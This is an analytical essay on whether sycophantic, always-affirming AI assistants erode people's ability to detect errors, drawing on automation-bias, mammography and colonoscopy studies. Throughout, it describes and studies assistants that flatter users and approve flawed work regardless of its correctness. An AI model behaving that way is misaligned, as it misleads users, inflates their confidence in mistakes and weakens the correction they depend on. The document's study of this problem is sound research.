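# Measuring whether affirming AI assistants weaken users' own error detection

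## What would count as a loss of error detection

An AI assistant is affirming when it endorses its user's views, plans or work whether or not they are right. Chatbots often do this, and researchers call agreement or flattery that the facts do not warrant "sycophancy". Several experiments have studied how an agreeable chatbot affects a user's judgment within a single session. It is harder to test whether months of such help would leave people worse at catching errors by themselves.

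Suppose an analyst shows an assistant a comparison of two sales regions. The analyst has dropped every customer who cancelled, so the region with more cancellations looks healthier than it is. The assistant calls the analysis clear and convincing. A month later, a colleague sends the analyst a report on two training courses that leaves everyone who quit out of the averages. The analyst reviews it alone and approves it.

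Approving one flawed report does not establish that the assistant weakened the analyst's error detection. The analyst may never have been able to spot this flaw, and even if something has changed, one report is not enough to tell what.

### What the assistant did

Researchers define sycophancy in different ways. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, use the term for a tendency to agree with users, flatter them and help them save face even where criticism would be more useful. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices solving problems with chatbots, counts both reinforcing a user's incorrect beliefs and always validating the user's perspective. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier experiments variously measured sycophancy as agreeing with false claims,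 taking the user's side in a personal conflict, supporting the user's politics, or failing to question how the user framed a request.

Ibrahim and colleagues settle on active affirmation of the user's views and reasoning, which is close to what "affirming" means here. They compare it with a neutral assistant that presents several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Some of their studies add a challenging assistant, which argues back. If users of an affirming assistant do worse than users of a challenging one, the challenge may have helped and the affirmation may have had no effect.

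The analyst's assistant counts as affirming, for the purpose of error detection, because it would have given the same approval to a sound analysis and a broken one. Its warmth is not the problem, since it could have been just as friendly and still asked where the cancelled customers went. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, grade replies from critical through neutral and affirmative to sycophantic and hyper-sycophantic, and they treat limited, polite validation as normal and often useful.

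### Deference, effort and skill

While the assistant is present, the analyst may take its approval as a reason to stop looking for errors. This is called automation bias, the tendency to miss problems that an aid fails to flag or to follow its wrong advice. According to the research that Gan and Gan (2026) review in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, experts show this bias too, and neither training nor instructions have prevented it. Automation bias could explain why the analyst never fixed the sales comparison, but it cannot directly explain the approval a month later, when the analyst had no assistant to defer to.

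Reduced effort could count as a loss of error detection. Complacency means checking an automated system less than its actual reliability justifies, and Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that it arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. The term strictly covers behaviour toward a system that is running, but a habit of light checking might persist after the system is gone. After a month of praise for every draft, the analyst may skim reports out of habit, yet could still find the missing dropouts if the stakes were high enough.

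Deskilling is a lasting fall in what a person can do without the aid. Here the analyst reads the colleague's report slowly, looks for problems, and misses a gap that would have been obvious to them a year earlier. Some writers on medicine use the word more loosely. *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care* adopts a definition under which clinicians are deskilled once they have fewer opportunities to exercise a skill. By that definition, almost any aid that takes over work deskills people, which leaves nothing to measure. A test can support or refute only the narrower claim that ability has fallen.

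Deskilling would look much the same on a test as two related outcomes. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) separates it from never-skilling, where the ability does not form, and from mis-skilling, where a clinician's later reasoning incorporates erroneous or biased output from an AI system. Mis-skilling seems to fit affirmation especially well. The analyst may have come away from that first conversation believing that dropping cancelled customers is sound practice. In that case no skill has faded, and one clear correction might be enough, whereas a faded skill would presumably need practice.

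Gan and Gan draw similar distinctions and add a case, the expert who has not been following the current situation. This case matters in a control room, where an operator may have to take over halfway through an emergency, but a reviewer who opens a new document has much less to catch up on.

### Lost practice and lost correction

The worry that automation weakens the skill needed to supervise it is usually traced to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she wrote about process plants and flight decks, where designers automated what they could and left people to monitor the machinery and take over when it failed. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than average.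 Bainbridge also suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on skills their operators had gained from manual work, which later generations would not have.

Bainbridge gave two reasons why skill at diagnosis, as opposed to handling controls, declines. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and this kind of knowledge "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness." These conditions are separate, and an assistant can interfere with either.

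Any aid, even a very accurate one, can remove practice at finding errors. If software checks every analysis for missing customers, the analyst stops checking for them. The analyst has less reason to keep checking as the software gets better, which is why Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training.

An affirming assistant can also remove correction. The analyst in the example got plenty of practice by building the whole comparison themselves, but the assistant didn't tell them it was wrong. *Ontological deskilling*, a paper on physicians' expertise, finds the loss of both practice and correction in existing accounts of how clinical skill weakens, which describe missed "opportunities for repetition, correction, and consolidation." With automated diagnosis, the two losses tend to occur together, since a trainee who doesn't read the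 scan has no reading to correct. With an affirming assistant, a user can do all of the work and still learn nothing from the mistakes in it.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives a formal argument for why an agreeable chatbot does worse than merely fail to help. Consider a user who has seen some evidence d₀, forms a hypothesis h\*, and tells a chatbot about it. An unbiased source would draw its next example from the world, but an agreeable one draws it from p(d | h\*), the distribution of examples expected if h\* were true. Suppose the user takes the example at face value and updates by Bayes' rule. Averaged over the hypotheses users might have stated and the replies they might have received, the expected belief in any hypothesis h after the reply is p(h | d₀), the same as before. The conversation therefore moves users as a group no closer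 to the truth, while each user grows more certain with every fitting example. This can happen without vanity or wishful thinking, as long as the user mistakenly assumes that the examples came from the world.

Batista and Griffiths had people guess the rule behind triples of numbers while a chatbot supplied further triples. With the chatbot's default behaviour, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% when the triples came from a random list that satisfied it. That is decent evidence that users are less likely to discover their guess is wrong when replies are fitted to it. It is not evidence of a lasting loss of error detection, because the median participant finished in 5.4 minutes and discovering a rule is a different task from spotting a fault in finished work.

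The effect of lost correction over months probably depends on what other correction the user gets. If a manager catches the error in the sales comparison the following week, or the healthier-looking region then misses its targets, the analyst still learns the lesson and the praise has only delayed it. The risk is greater where the assistant replaces the colleague who used to read drafts, or where mistakes stay hidden unless someone looks for them.

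### Whose errors

Error detection includes at least three skills: finding mistakes in one's own work, in other people's work, and in the assistant's output. A person could get worse at one without getting worse at the others.

Lost correction should first affect how well users detect their own mistakes, because the assistant approved those. It affects how well they detect mistakes in other people's work only if the same flaw appears there, as it did in the colleague's report. Automation bias, by contrast, mostly concerns the assistant's output, such as a wrong recommendation or a missing warning.

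When an assistant is affirming, the user's errors are hard to separate from the assistant's. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), which concerns students working with chatbots, describes a form of overreliance in which students defer to an assistant's feedback without noticing that it depends on their own earlier answers. Because the feedback partly repeats the student's own answer, a student who accepts it when that answer is wrong misses both their own error and the assistant's.

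Error detection is much easier to test on other people's work than on participants' own, because every participant can review the same documents. But the harm from affirmation ought to begin with people's own work, where they make different mistakes and different numbers of them, and careful analysts make few errors to score. A study that used only other people's work could therefore miss a decline in how well participants detect their own errors.

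### Hits, false alarms and the bar for objecting

Suppose an analyst reviews a stack of reports, some faulty and some sound, and objects to or approves each one. Objecting to a faulty report is a hit, and approving it is a miss. Objecting to a sound report is a false alarm. A measure of error detection has to count false alarms as well as hits, because an analyst who objects to every report has a hit rate of 100%.

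Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for experiments on perception, handles this by assuming that each report strikes the reviewer as more or less suspicious. Faulty reports seem more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, since some sound reports look odd and some faulty ones look fine. The reviewer objects whenever suspicion passes a certain bar. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate together then give two separate quantities, for which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the formulas:

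d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z takes a percentage and gives the point that has that percentage of the area under the bell curve to its left, measuring the point's position in standard deviations above the middle. Half the area lies left of the middle, so z(50%) is 0. Similarly, z(80%) is 0.84, and by symmetry z(20%) is −0.84.

Sensitivity, d′, is the difference between a reviewer's average suspicion of faulty work and their average suspicion of sound work. When d′ is zero, the reviewer cannot tell faulty work from sound work. The criterion, c, is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer objects, measured from the midpoint between those two averages. A positive c means the reviewer wants a lot of evidence before objecting, and a negative c means they object readily.

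A reviewer might score 80% hits and 20% false alarms on a test at the start, then get either of two scores some months later. The percentage correct is calculated for equal numbers of faulty and sound reports.

| | Hits | False alarms | Correct overall | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 80% | 20% | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Later, possibility A | 60% | 8% | 76% | 1.66 | 0.58 |
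| Later, possibility B | 60% | 20% | 70% | 1.09 | 0.29 |

In both later scores, the reviewer misses twice as many errors as before, and the overall percentage falls. In A, the reviewer still separates faulty work from sound work almost exactly as well as at the start and has only become more reluctant to object. B shows a real loss of sensitivity, with d′ dropping from about 1.7 to about 1.1.

In B, c has risen even though the reviewer objects to sound reports as often as before. The reviewer's threshold for objecting has not moved relative to sound work. But c is measured from the midpoint between sound and faulty work, and that midpoint has shifted because faulty work has moved closer to sound work. The same threshold now falls on the cautious side of the midpoint. A rise in c alongside a fall in d′ therefore does not by itself show that a reviewer has become more reluctant to object.

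Error detection can also decline while the hit rate stays the same. A reviewer who still catches 80% of errors but now objects to 40% of sound reports has the same d′ as in B.

Reluctance still does harm, since the extra missed errors in A are as real as those in B, but it needs a different remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of quality-control inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This usually happens because the inspectors' criterion changes, and remedies that work for that would fail if their sensitivity had declined. An analyst who has spent months with an assistant that never objects might well become more like A, and an instruction to flag anything doubtful could be enough to reverse the change.

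d′ is independent of the reviewer's bar only if suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for both kinds of report. Stanislaw and Todorov regard the equal-spread assumption as particularly suspect, and an experimenter can test it with graded ratings but not with plain yes-or-no answers. Real scores also carry sampling error. The more serious problem here is that d′ falls with reduced effort as well as lost skill, because a reviewer who skims takes in less of what distinguishes a faulty report from a sound one. Possibility B rules out mere reluctance, but to conclude that the reviewer has lost skill, an experimenter would need some further reason to think the reviewer was trying.

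### Why the assistant has to be absent

Watching how people perform in ordinary use, with the assistant running, would be much simpler. Naveed and Fain did something similar with email writing. Participants drafted an email unaided, got feedback from assistants that ranged from objective to heavily sycophantic, and then revised. Final quality did not differ significantly between the assistants, which is mildly reassuring about the emails. But every final draft came after at least two rounds of feedback, so the study doesn't show what the writers would do without it.

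The gap between assisted results and learning is general. Greengrass points to research in which the conditions that make a task take more effort also help people retain more, so an aid that makes the task easier may improve the result but reduce what people learn. Ru (2026) argues in *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* that similar results can come from quite different divisions of work between person and machine, which leave people practising different things.

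Gan and Gan's model shows how large the distortion could be. In it, d′² for a person and an automated checker together equals the person's own d′² plus the checker's. If the reviewer whose d′ fell from 1.68 to 1.09 also used a fairly good checker, with a d′² of 6.25, the combined d′ would fall from 3.01 to 2.73. With the bar at the halfway point, the share of errors caught would fall from 80% to 71% for the reviewer alone, but only from 93% to 91% for the reviewer with the checker. This assumes that the two sources are independent and that the reviewer makes full use of the checker, neither of which is likely to hold exactly.

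Gan and Gan also let simulated organisations decide how much human practice to maintain. The organisation with the best checker caught the most errors while the checker worked (99.3%) but the fewest when it first failed (21.5%). The one with the weakest checker caught 86.8% and 75.0%. Gan and Gan chose the parameters, so these figures illustrate a possible effect but do not estimate its size.

An affirming assistant can make it look as though an analyst has lost skill when they have not, whereas a good aid can hide a real loss. An assistant that approves everything has no hits and no false alarms, and most researchers would assign it a d′ of 0. Its approval gives the analyst no evidence about whether there is an error. If the analyst ignores it, the assisted score equals the unassisted one. If the analyst defers to it, the assisted score drops even though the analyst's skill is intact, and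 may recover as soon as the assistant is removed.

The relevant test, then, is to have the analyst review unfamiliar reports without the assistant. Some reports contain flaws known only to the tester, and enough are sound that the tester can count false alarms. The tester compares the result with the analyst's score on a comparable set reviewed before the first conversation with the assistant.

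## Errors missed while a decision aid is running

Most of the classic experiments on decision aids (tools that flag, recommend or check while a person stays responsible for the judgment) tested people with the aid switched on, so they can't show whether anyone lost a skill. They do measure how many errors people miss when an aid gives no warning or wrong advice, and they offer some evidence on whether experience reduces these misses.

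### Monitoring in a flight simulator

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simple computer simulation for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability (the share of malfunctions it detected) stayed high for some participants, stayed low for others, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for the rest.

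After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its failures than people using one whose reliability varied. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently and the routine's reliability made no difference.

Consistency seems to have mattered more here than quality, since the constant condition included a routine that was always poor. The single-task result also suggests that people could detect the failures. They stopped doing so within half an hour when they also had to attend to steering and fuel.

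To test whether people would do better without automation, a study needs a group that has none, as in the experiment Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes, using a joystick to track a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Over the eight flights, 100 events required a button press, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned them that the aid could fail and told them that the gauges and map were always right.

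The aid did not announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). On another six events, the aid made recommendations that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Skitka calls the missed events omission errors and the followed recommendations commission errors.

The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events the aid called correctly, which more than offset their losses on the other 12. Anyone who looked only at the total would have judged the aid a success and overlooked a more than tenfold rise in missed events.

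The students made errors even though they underestimated the aid's reliability. They thought it announced about 81% of events, but it announced 94%. Those who said that it let them off-load responsibility, or that it made them more accurate, made more errors of both kinds, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.66. However, they answered these questions after the flights, so they may have been describing how much they had relied on the aid.

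Results from undergraduates with ten minutes of practice provide little evidence about expertise. Skitka mentions a companion simulator study in which two-person crews of pilots also showed automation bias. That study did not test pilots flying alone, so it could not show whether the second crew member helped.

### Cancers the software did not mark

Mammography offers a test on professionals doing something close to their real job. Radiologists and other trained readers examine breast X-rays and decide whom to recall for further tests. Computer-aided detection software marks areas that might be abnormal so that readers don't overlook them.

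A British trial had 50 readers judge 180 mammography cases with and without marks from computer-aided detection (CAD) software, and found that the marks had no significant average effect on cancers caught or false alarms. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examined what happened when the software failed, which it had seldom done in the trial. The researchers assembled 60 new cases, 30 of them cancers, and deliberately included 20 cancers that the software had missed. It had marked the wrong area in 11 of these and nothing in the other nine.

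Twenty readers from the original trial saw these cases with the software's output and recalled 52% of the cancers. This was so low that Alberdi and colleagues suspected the cases were just very hard. They recruited 19 other readers to judge the same cases without the output, and those readers recalled 68% of the cancers.

| Share of cases recalled | With the software's output | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
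| Cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers marked in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers left unmarked | 21% | 46% |
| Normal cases with a mark | 8% | 13% |
| Normal cases left unmarked | 6% | 12% |

The difference is large, but readers were not randomly assigned to see the output, because Alberdi and colleagues added the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Radiologists made up 12 of the 20 readers with the output and six of the 19 without it, which if anything should have favoured the readers with the output. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the images, but the gap remained when Alberdi and colleagues stopped counting them as cancers. The recall rates for unmarked cancers then rose to 33% with the output and 54% without.

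For unmarked cases alone, the averages in the table give a criterion (c) of 1.18 with the output and 0.64 without it, and a sensitivity (d′) of 0.75 with it and 1.07 without. Readers who saw no mark apparently wanted more evidence before recalling a patient, and the halved false-alarm rate supports this. They may also have been somewhat worse at telling cancers from normal cases. These values are rough because they pool all the readers and rest on nine cancers.

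The readers may have been acting reasonably. Each test set in the original trial had only one or two unmarked cancers and six to 11 unmarked normal cases. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. The readers had learned from the earlier sets that an unmarked case was probably normal, and nobody told them this had changed. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Alberdi and colleagues acknowledge that treating a missing mark as reassurance could be rational, given how many false marks the software produced.

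Like a missing mark from the software, an affirming assistant's approval suggests that nothing is wrong. But a missing mark carried some information, unlike indiscriminate approval, so the user's only comparable excuse for relying on the assistant's approval is that they may not know how indiscriminate it is.

### Whether expertise helps

The original trial had a null result, but a later analysis found some variation in the software's effect across readers and cases. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the 60 cancers among the trial's 180 cases. They defined a cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without the software, and a reader's discriminating ability as the share of cancers they recalled minus the share of normal cases they recalled, also without the software. They then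 modelled how the software's marks changed the chance of a correct recall for each combination of reader and case.

The software's marks raised the recall of the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points among the 44 less discriminating readers. Among the six best readers, the marks lowered the recall of the 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). Those six had recalled about 40% of the difficult cancers without the software, compared with 29% for everyone else, but they lost this advantage when they used it.

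This is the most striking evidence that expertise might not protect people, but it is weak on its own. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the cut-offs between groups after seeing the results, and the fall amounts to about 13 decisions by six people. They also selected those six by their scores without the software, so luck may have raised those scores and made the fall look larger. They doubt this, because discriminating ability did not correlate significantly with the share of cancers a reader caught.

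Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of experience more directly in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggested ratings presented as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which presumably built trust, and some of the remaining 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026) gives the results by experience in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

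Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The drop in accuracy between correct and wrong suggestions overstates the harm from wrong ones, because part of it reflects the help from correct ones. The radiologists had a suggestion every time, so the study can't show how large that part is.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers judge 20 brain scans with and without AI findings, some of which pointed to aneurysms that weren't there. When the AI raised a false alarm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. The share fell from 60% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 ratings.

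One possible reason for the mixed results is that a false alarm gives an expert something to check. The expert can look at a marked vessel and recognise a harmless variation. When the software misses a cancer, there is no mark to examine, so the expert has to search the whole image as carefully as they would without the software.

People can miss errors of this kind and still get better results overall, as Skitka's students did. Sánchez reports that a Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or in the standard way. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with standard reading. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, when missed ones would tend to appear, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76 with standard reading).

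### Attention as a common cause

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping, with attention central to both. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that automation bias also depends on where people direct their attention, whereas researchers had tended to regard it as a decision-making bias in which people give a machine's advice too much weight. Someone whose attention is elsewhere will miss both a malfunction that the aid didn't announce and a gauge reading that contradicts the aid's recommendation. They found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

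The 1993 experiment fits this account well, since the problem disappeared when people had only one task. Eye-tracking data support it more directly. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade report on a study in *Radiology*, says that median sensitivity (here the share of cancers caught) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. In those cases the radiologists also fixated less and looked for a shorter time.

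Attention may not explain every missed error, however. Alberdi and colleagues had told their readers to examine the images before looking at the software's output. The researchers had reason to think that some readers saw an abnormality, noticed that the software hadn't marked it, and decided that it was harmless. Looking harder would do little to help these readers. They are probably a closer match than inattentive readers to a user who doubts their own work but drops the doubt when an assistant approves.

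### Wrong advice from language models

A language model gives its advice in prose, often with reasons, and users may have no gauge to check it against. There is less evidence on how professionals handle wrong advice from these models than from image software. One of the nine main studies Sánchez appraised is a trial in which a model's erroneous advice misled physicians who had been trained in AI literacy. Evidently, neither that training nor their medical education fully protected them. Sánchez classes the evidence of harm from reliance as coming from single studies or limited designs, too weak to establish how large or lasting the effects are.

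Professionals can also rely on an assistant too little. In a randomized trial of diagnostic reasoning that Sánchez describes, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference well within chance. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians evidently failed to use much of its correct advice. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the trial is a reminder that teaching people to distrust an assistant does harm whenever the assistant is right.

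### Training people on the aid's failures

Skitka's second experiment tested several remedies on 144 students, who all had the aid. Some worked alone and some in pairs. One group was told they could check the aid's directives against the instruments, another was told they must, and a third learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" with every directive.

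Only the teaching about errors made a measurable difference. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 under the ordinary instructions and 3.31 among those told they must verify. That is about a third fewer than under the ordinary instructions, but still more than two in five of the wrong directives. The teaching did not reduce omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six across all the groups. A second crew member and the "Verify" prompt had no significant effect on either kind of error.

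In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 participants run a simulated process plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants encountered faults for which the aid raised no alarm, while others were only told that this might happen. The first group later relied less on the alarms and made fewer omission errors. However, they checked the aid's diagnoses no more than the others did and were just as likely to follow a wrong one.

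The contrast makes some sense, because a person can apply a warning about bad recommendations each time one appears, but a missing alarm gives no such cue, so the person needs a habit of checking without one. The benefit also seems narrow, since trainees who had learned not to trust the alarms did not extend that distrust to the diagnoses. A training programme would probably have to include each kind of failure it was meant to guard against.

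Seeing failures also makes people less willing to use a tool. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a $0.50 reward if it succeeded. Bids averaged $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

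Those bids varied only weakly with the error rate. A person indifferent to risk, who expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstrations, would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, which may explain why they bid less than that. But they bid only six cents more for a tool that failed once in ten attempts than for one that failed five times, while the demonstrations implied a difference of 20 cents. The experiment measured willingness to use the tool, so it doesn't show whether people who saw more errors would have been any better at spotting one.

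### Committing to an answer first

Another approach is to make people record their own judgment before they see the aid's. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which people were more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they saw it before forming their own. Sánchez proposes that clinicians form hypotheses before consulting a system and investigate any disagreement, but presents this as an untested framework.

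The mammography results suggest that telling people to look for themselves first is not enough. Alberdi and colleagues' readers were told to look at the images first, but those who had the software's output still recalled fewer of the patients whose cancers it had missed. They did not have to write down a decision before seeing the output, and requiring that might have worked better.

A stricter rule, requiring each reader to reach a full unaided judgment on every case, would take time and stop the aid from saving work, which is often the reason for having it. In the Swedish trial, AI support cut the number of screen readings by 44%. An organisation could require a prior judgment on only a sample of cases, but the rest would have less protection.

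Committing first could even backfire with an affirming assistant. The method works by giving the person an independent opinion to compare with the aid's, but if the analyst announces a conclusion and the assistant endorses it, there is nothing to compare. The analyst would do better to write the conclusion down privately and leave it out when asking the assistant to assess the data.

### Why a miss is not evidence of lost skill

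In all of the experiments on missed errors, people missed the errors while the aid was running. Skitka's students who had an aid used it for little more than an hour. Nothing suggests that they had lost the ability to notice a gauge in its red zone. They might well have started catching such events again as soon as the experimenters switched the aid off, but nobody tested this.

The British mammography trial came closer, because its readers judged the same cases with and without the software, at least a week apart and in random order. In principle, someone could compare the unaided readings of people who had already used the software with those of people who hadn't yet. But each reader saw only 180 cases with the software's marks, which is very little exposure for someone who reads mammograms for a living. Researchers have come closer still by measuring doctors' detection during colonoscopies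 without AI after months of routine use.

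## Colonoscopy: detection without AI after months of using it

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining for polyps while slowly drawing the camera back out. The doctor looks especially for adenomas, polyps that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyses the camera's video and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp. Some clinics run the software for only some patients, so researchers can see how doctors who use it regularly perform without it.

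### A fall in four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres taking part in a randomized trial of AI detection. The centres introduced the software in late November and December 2021. From then on, the appointment date determined whether a patient's colonoscopy had AI support, and the equipment switched on or off automatically.

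The study's main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. The researchers also counted cancers, but not sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can become cancerous. Higher rates are associated with better prevention of bowel cancer, so the rate is a widely accepted measure of a doctor's performance.

Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced, leaving out each centre's first 100 procedures with the AI system in place. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. They found an adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).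 After adjustment for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times the odds before (0.53 to 0.89).

In the review of clinical reasoning cited earlier, Sánchez found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI.

Some of the secondary outcomes did not fall, however.

| Colonoscopies without AI | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |
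| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Adenomas per patient with at least one | 1.91 | 1.92 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Colonoscopies that found cancer | 6 (0.8%) | 8 (1.2%) |

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with the fact that neither adenomas per colonoscopy nor advanced adenomas declined significantly. The objection seems weak for adenomas per colonoscopy, which fell by a fifth, about the same proportion as the detection rate. That decline probably missed significance (p = 0.071) because the count varies so much from patient to patient.

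A better point is that the detection rate for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. But these are rare enough that the confidence interval allows for a rise or fall of about half. The results are also consistent with the doctors having begun to miss only small adenomas, which would matter less to patients.

### What else changed that winter

The trial randomized patients to have AI support or not only after the software was in place, so the comparison between before and after wasn't randomized. Anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop in detection.

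The centres' workload changed during the study. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, 734 of them with AI support. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, from August 2025, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that a more intense schedule may have left doctors with less time or made them more tired.

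Patients examined without AI in the second period were also slightly younger than those in the first (a median of 59 years against 62), and fewer were women (54.6% against 62.0%). Adenomas are more common in older people and in men, so the age difference would lower the detection rate and the sex difference would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both, but they could not fully adjust for the reason for the colonoscopy, which was not recorded for 37% of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a critique for the American College of Gastroenterology, thinks that some confounding probably remains and finds it unclear whether all the patients without AI in the second period had been randomly assigned to that group.

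The results with AI support add to the doubt that deskilling explains the drop. In an earlier randomized trial, the same system raised the detection rate by a relative 20% or so. If neither the doctors nor the patients had changed, it would have lifted the autumn rate without AI from 28.4% to about 34%. The actual rate with AI was 25.3% (186 of 734). If that winter's patients had fewer adenomas, the rate would be low both with and without AI, as it was. Deskilling could explain the low rate with AI only if the doctors had become worse by enough to cancel out the software's help.

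Budzyń and colleagues interpret these numbers differently, suggesting that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because exposure to it had already made doctors in the comparison group worse at detection.

The study also has no data on withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera. Longer inspections find more adenomas, so without these times nobody can tell whether the doctors recognised fewer of the adenomas on their screens or just moved the camera faster.

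The study included only 19 doctors, and the fall in detection rate was very uneven across centres. Based on the counts in the paper, the rate dropped from 39.7% to 27.6% at one centre and from 29.4% to 21.0% at another, but only from 22.9% to 19.0% and from 21.7% to 20.9% at the other two. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the large falls at the two centres with the highest initial rates could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That might explain why those centres fell furthest, but it would explain the fall in the overall average only if the first period had been unusually good overall.

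Five of the doctors were women, and their adenoma detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that chance could easily explain. If every group had kept its earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, and the five women account for about two thirds of that shortfall. The result therefore depends heavily on a few doctors, though that doesn't make it wrong.

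Budzyń and colleagues say that they kept the window short so that unrelated changes would have less time to interfere, and that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over a few months. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about natural drift, but if nearly three decades of practice keep a skill stable for a few months, it would also be surprising for deskilling to reduce it sharply in the same time.

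### Lost skill or changed habits

The doctors also had fairly little exposure to AI, averaging about 39 procedures each across the 734 done with AI support. They would have used the software in some of the excluded procedures too, and perhaps on screening patients before the suspension, but each had already done thousands of colonoscopies without it. Osmani raises the possibility that they were changing their habits without losing any skill.

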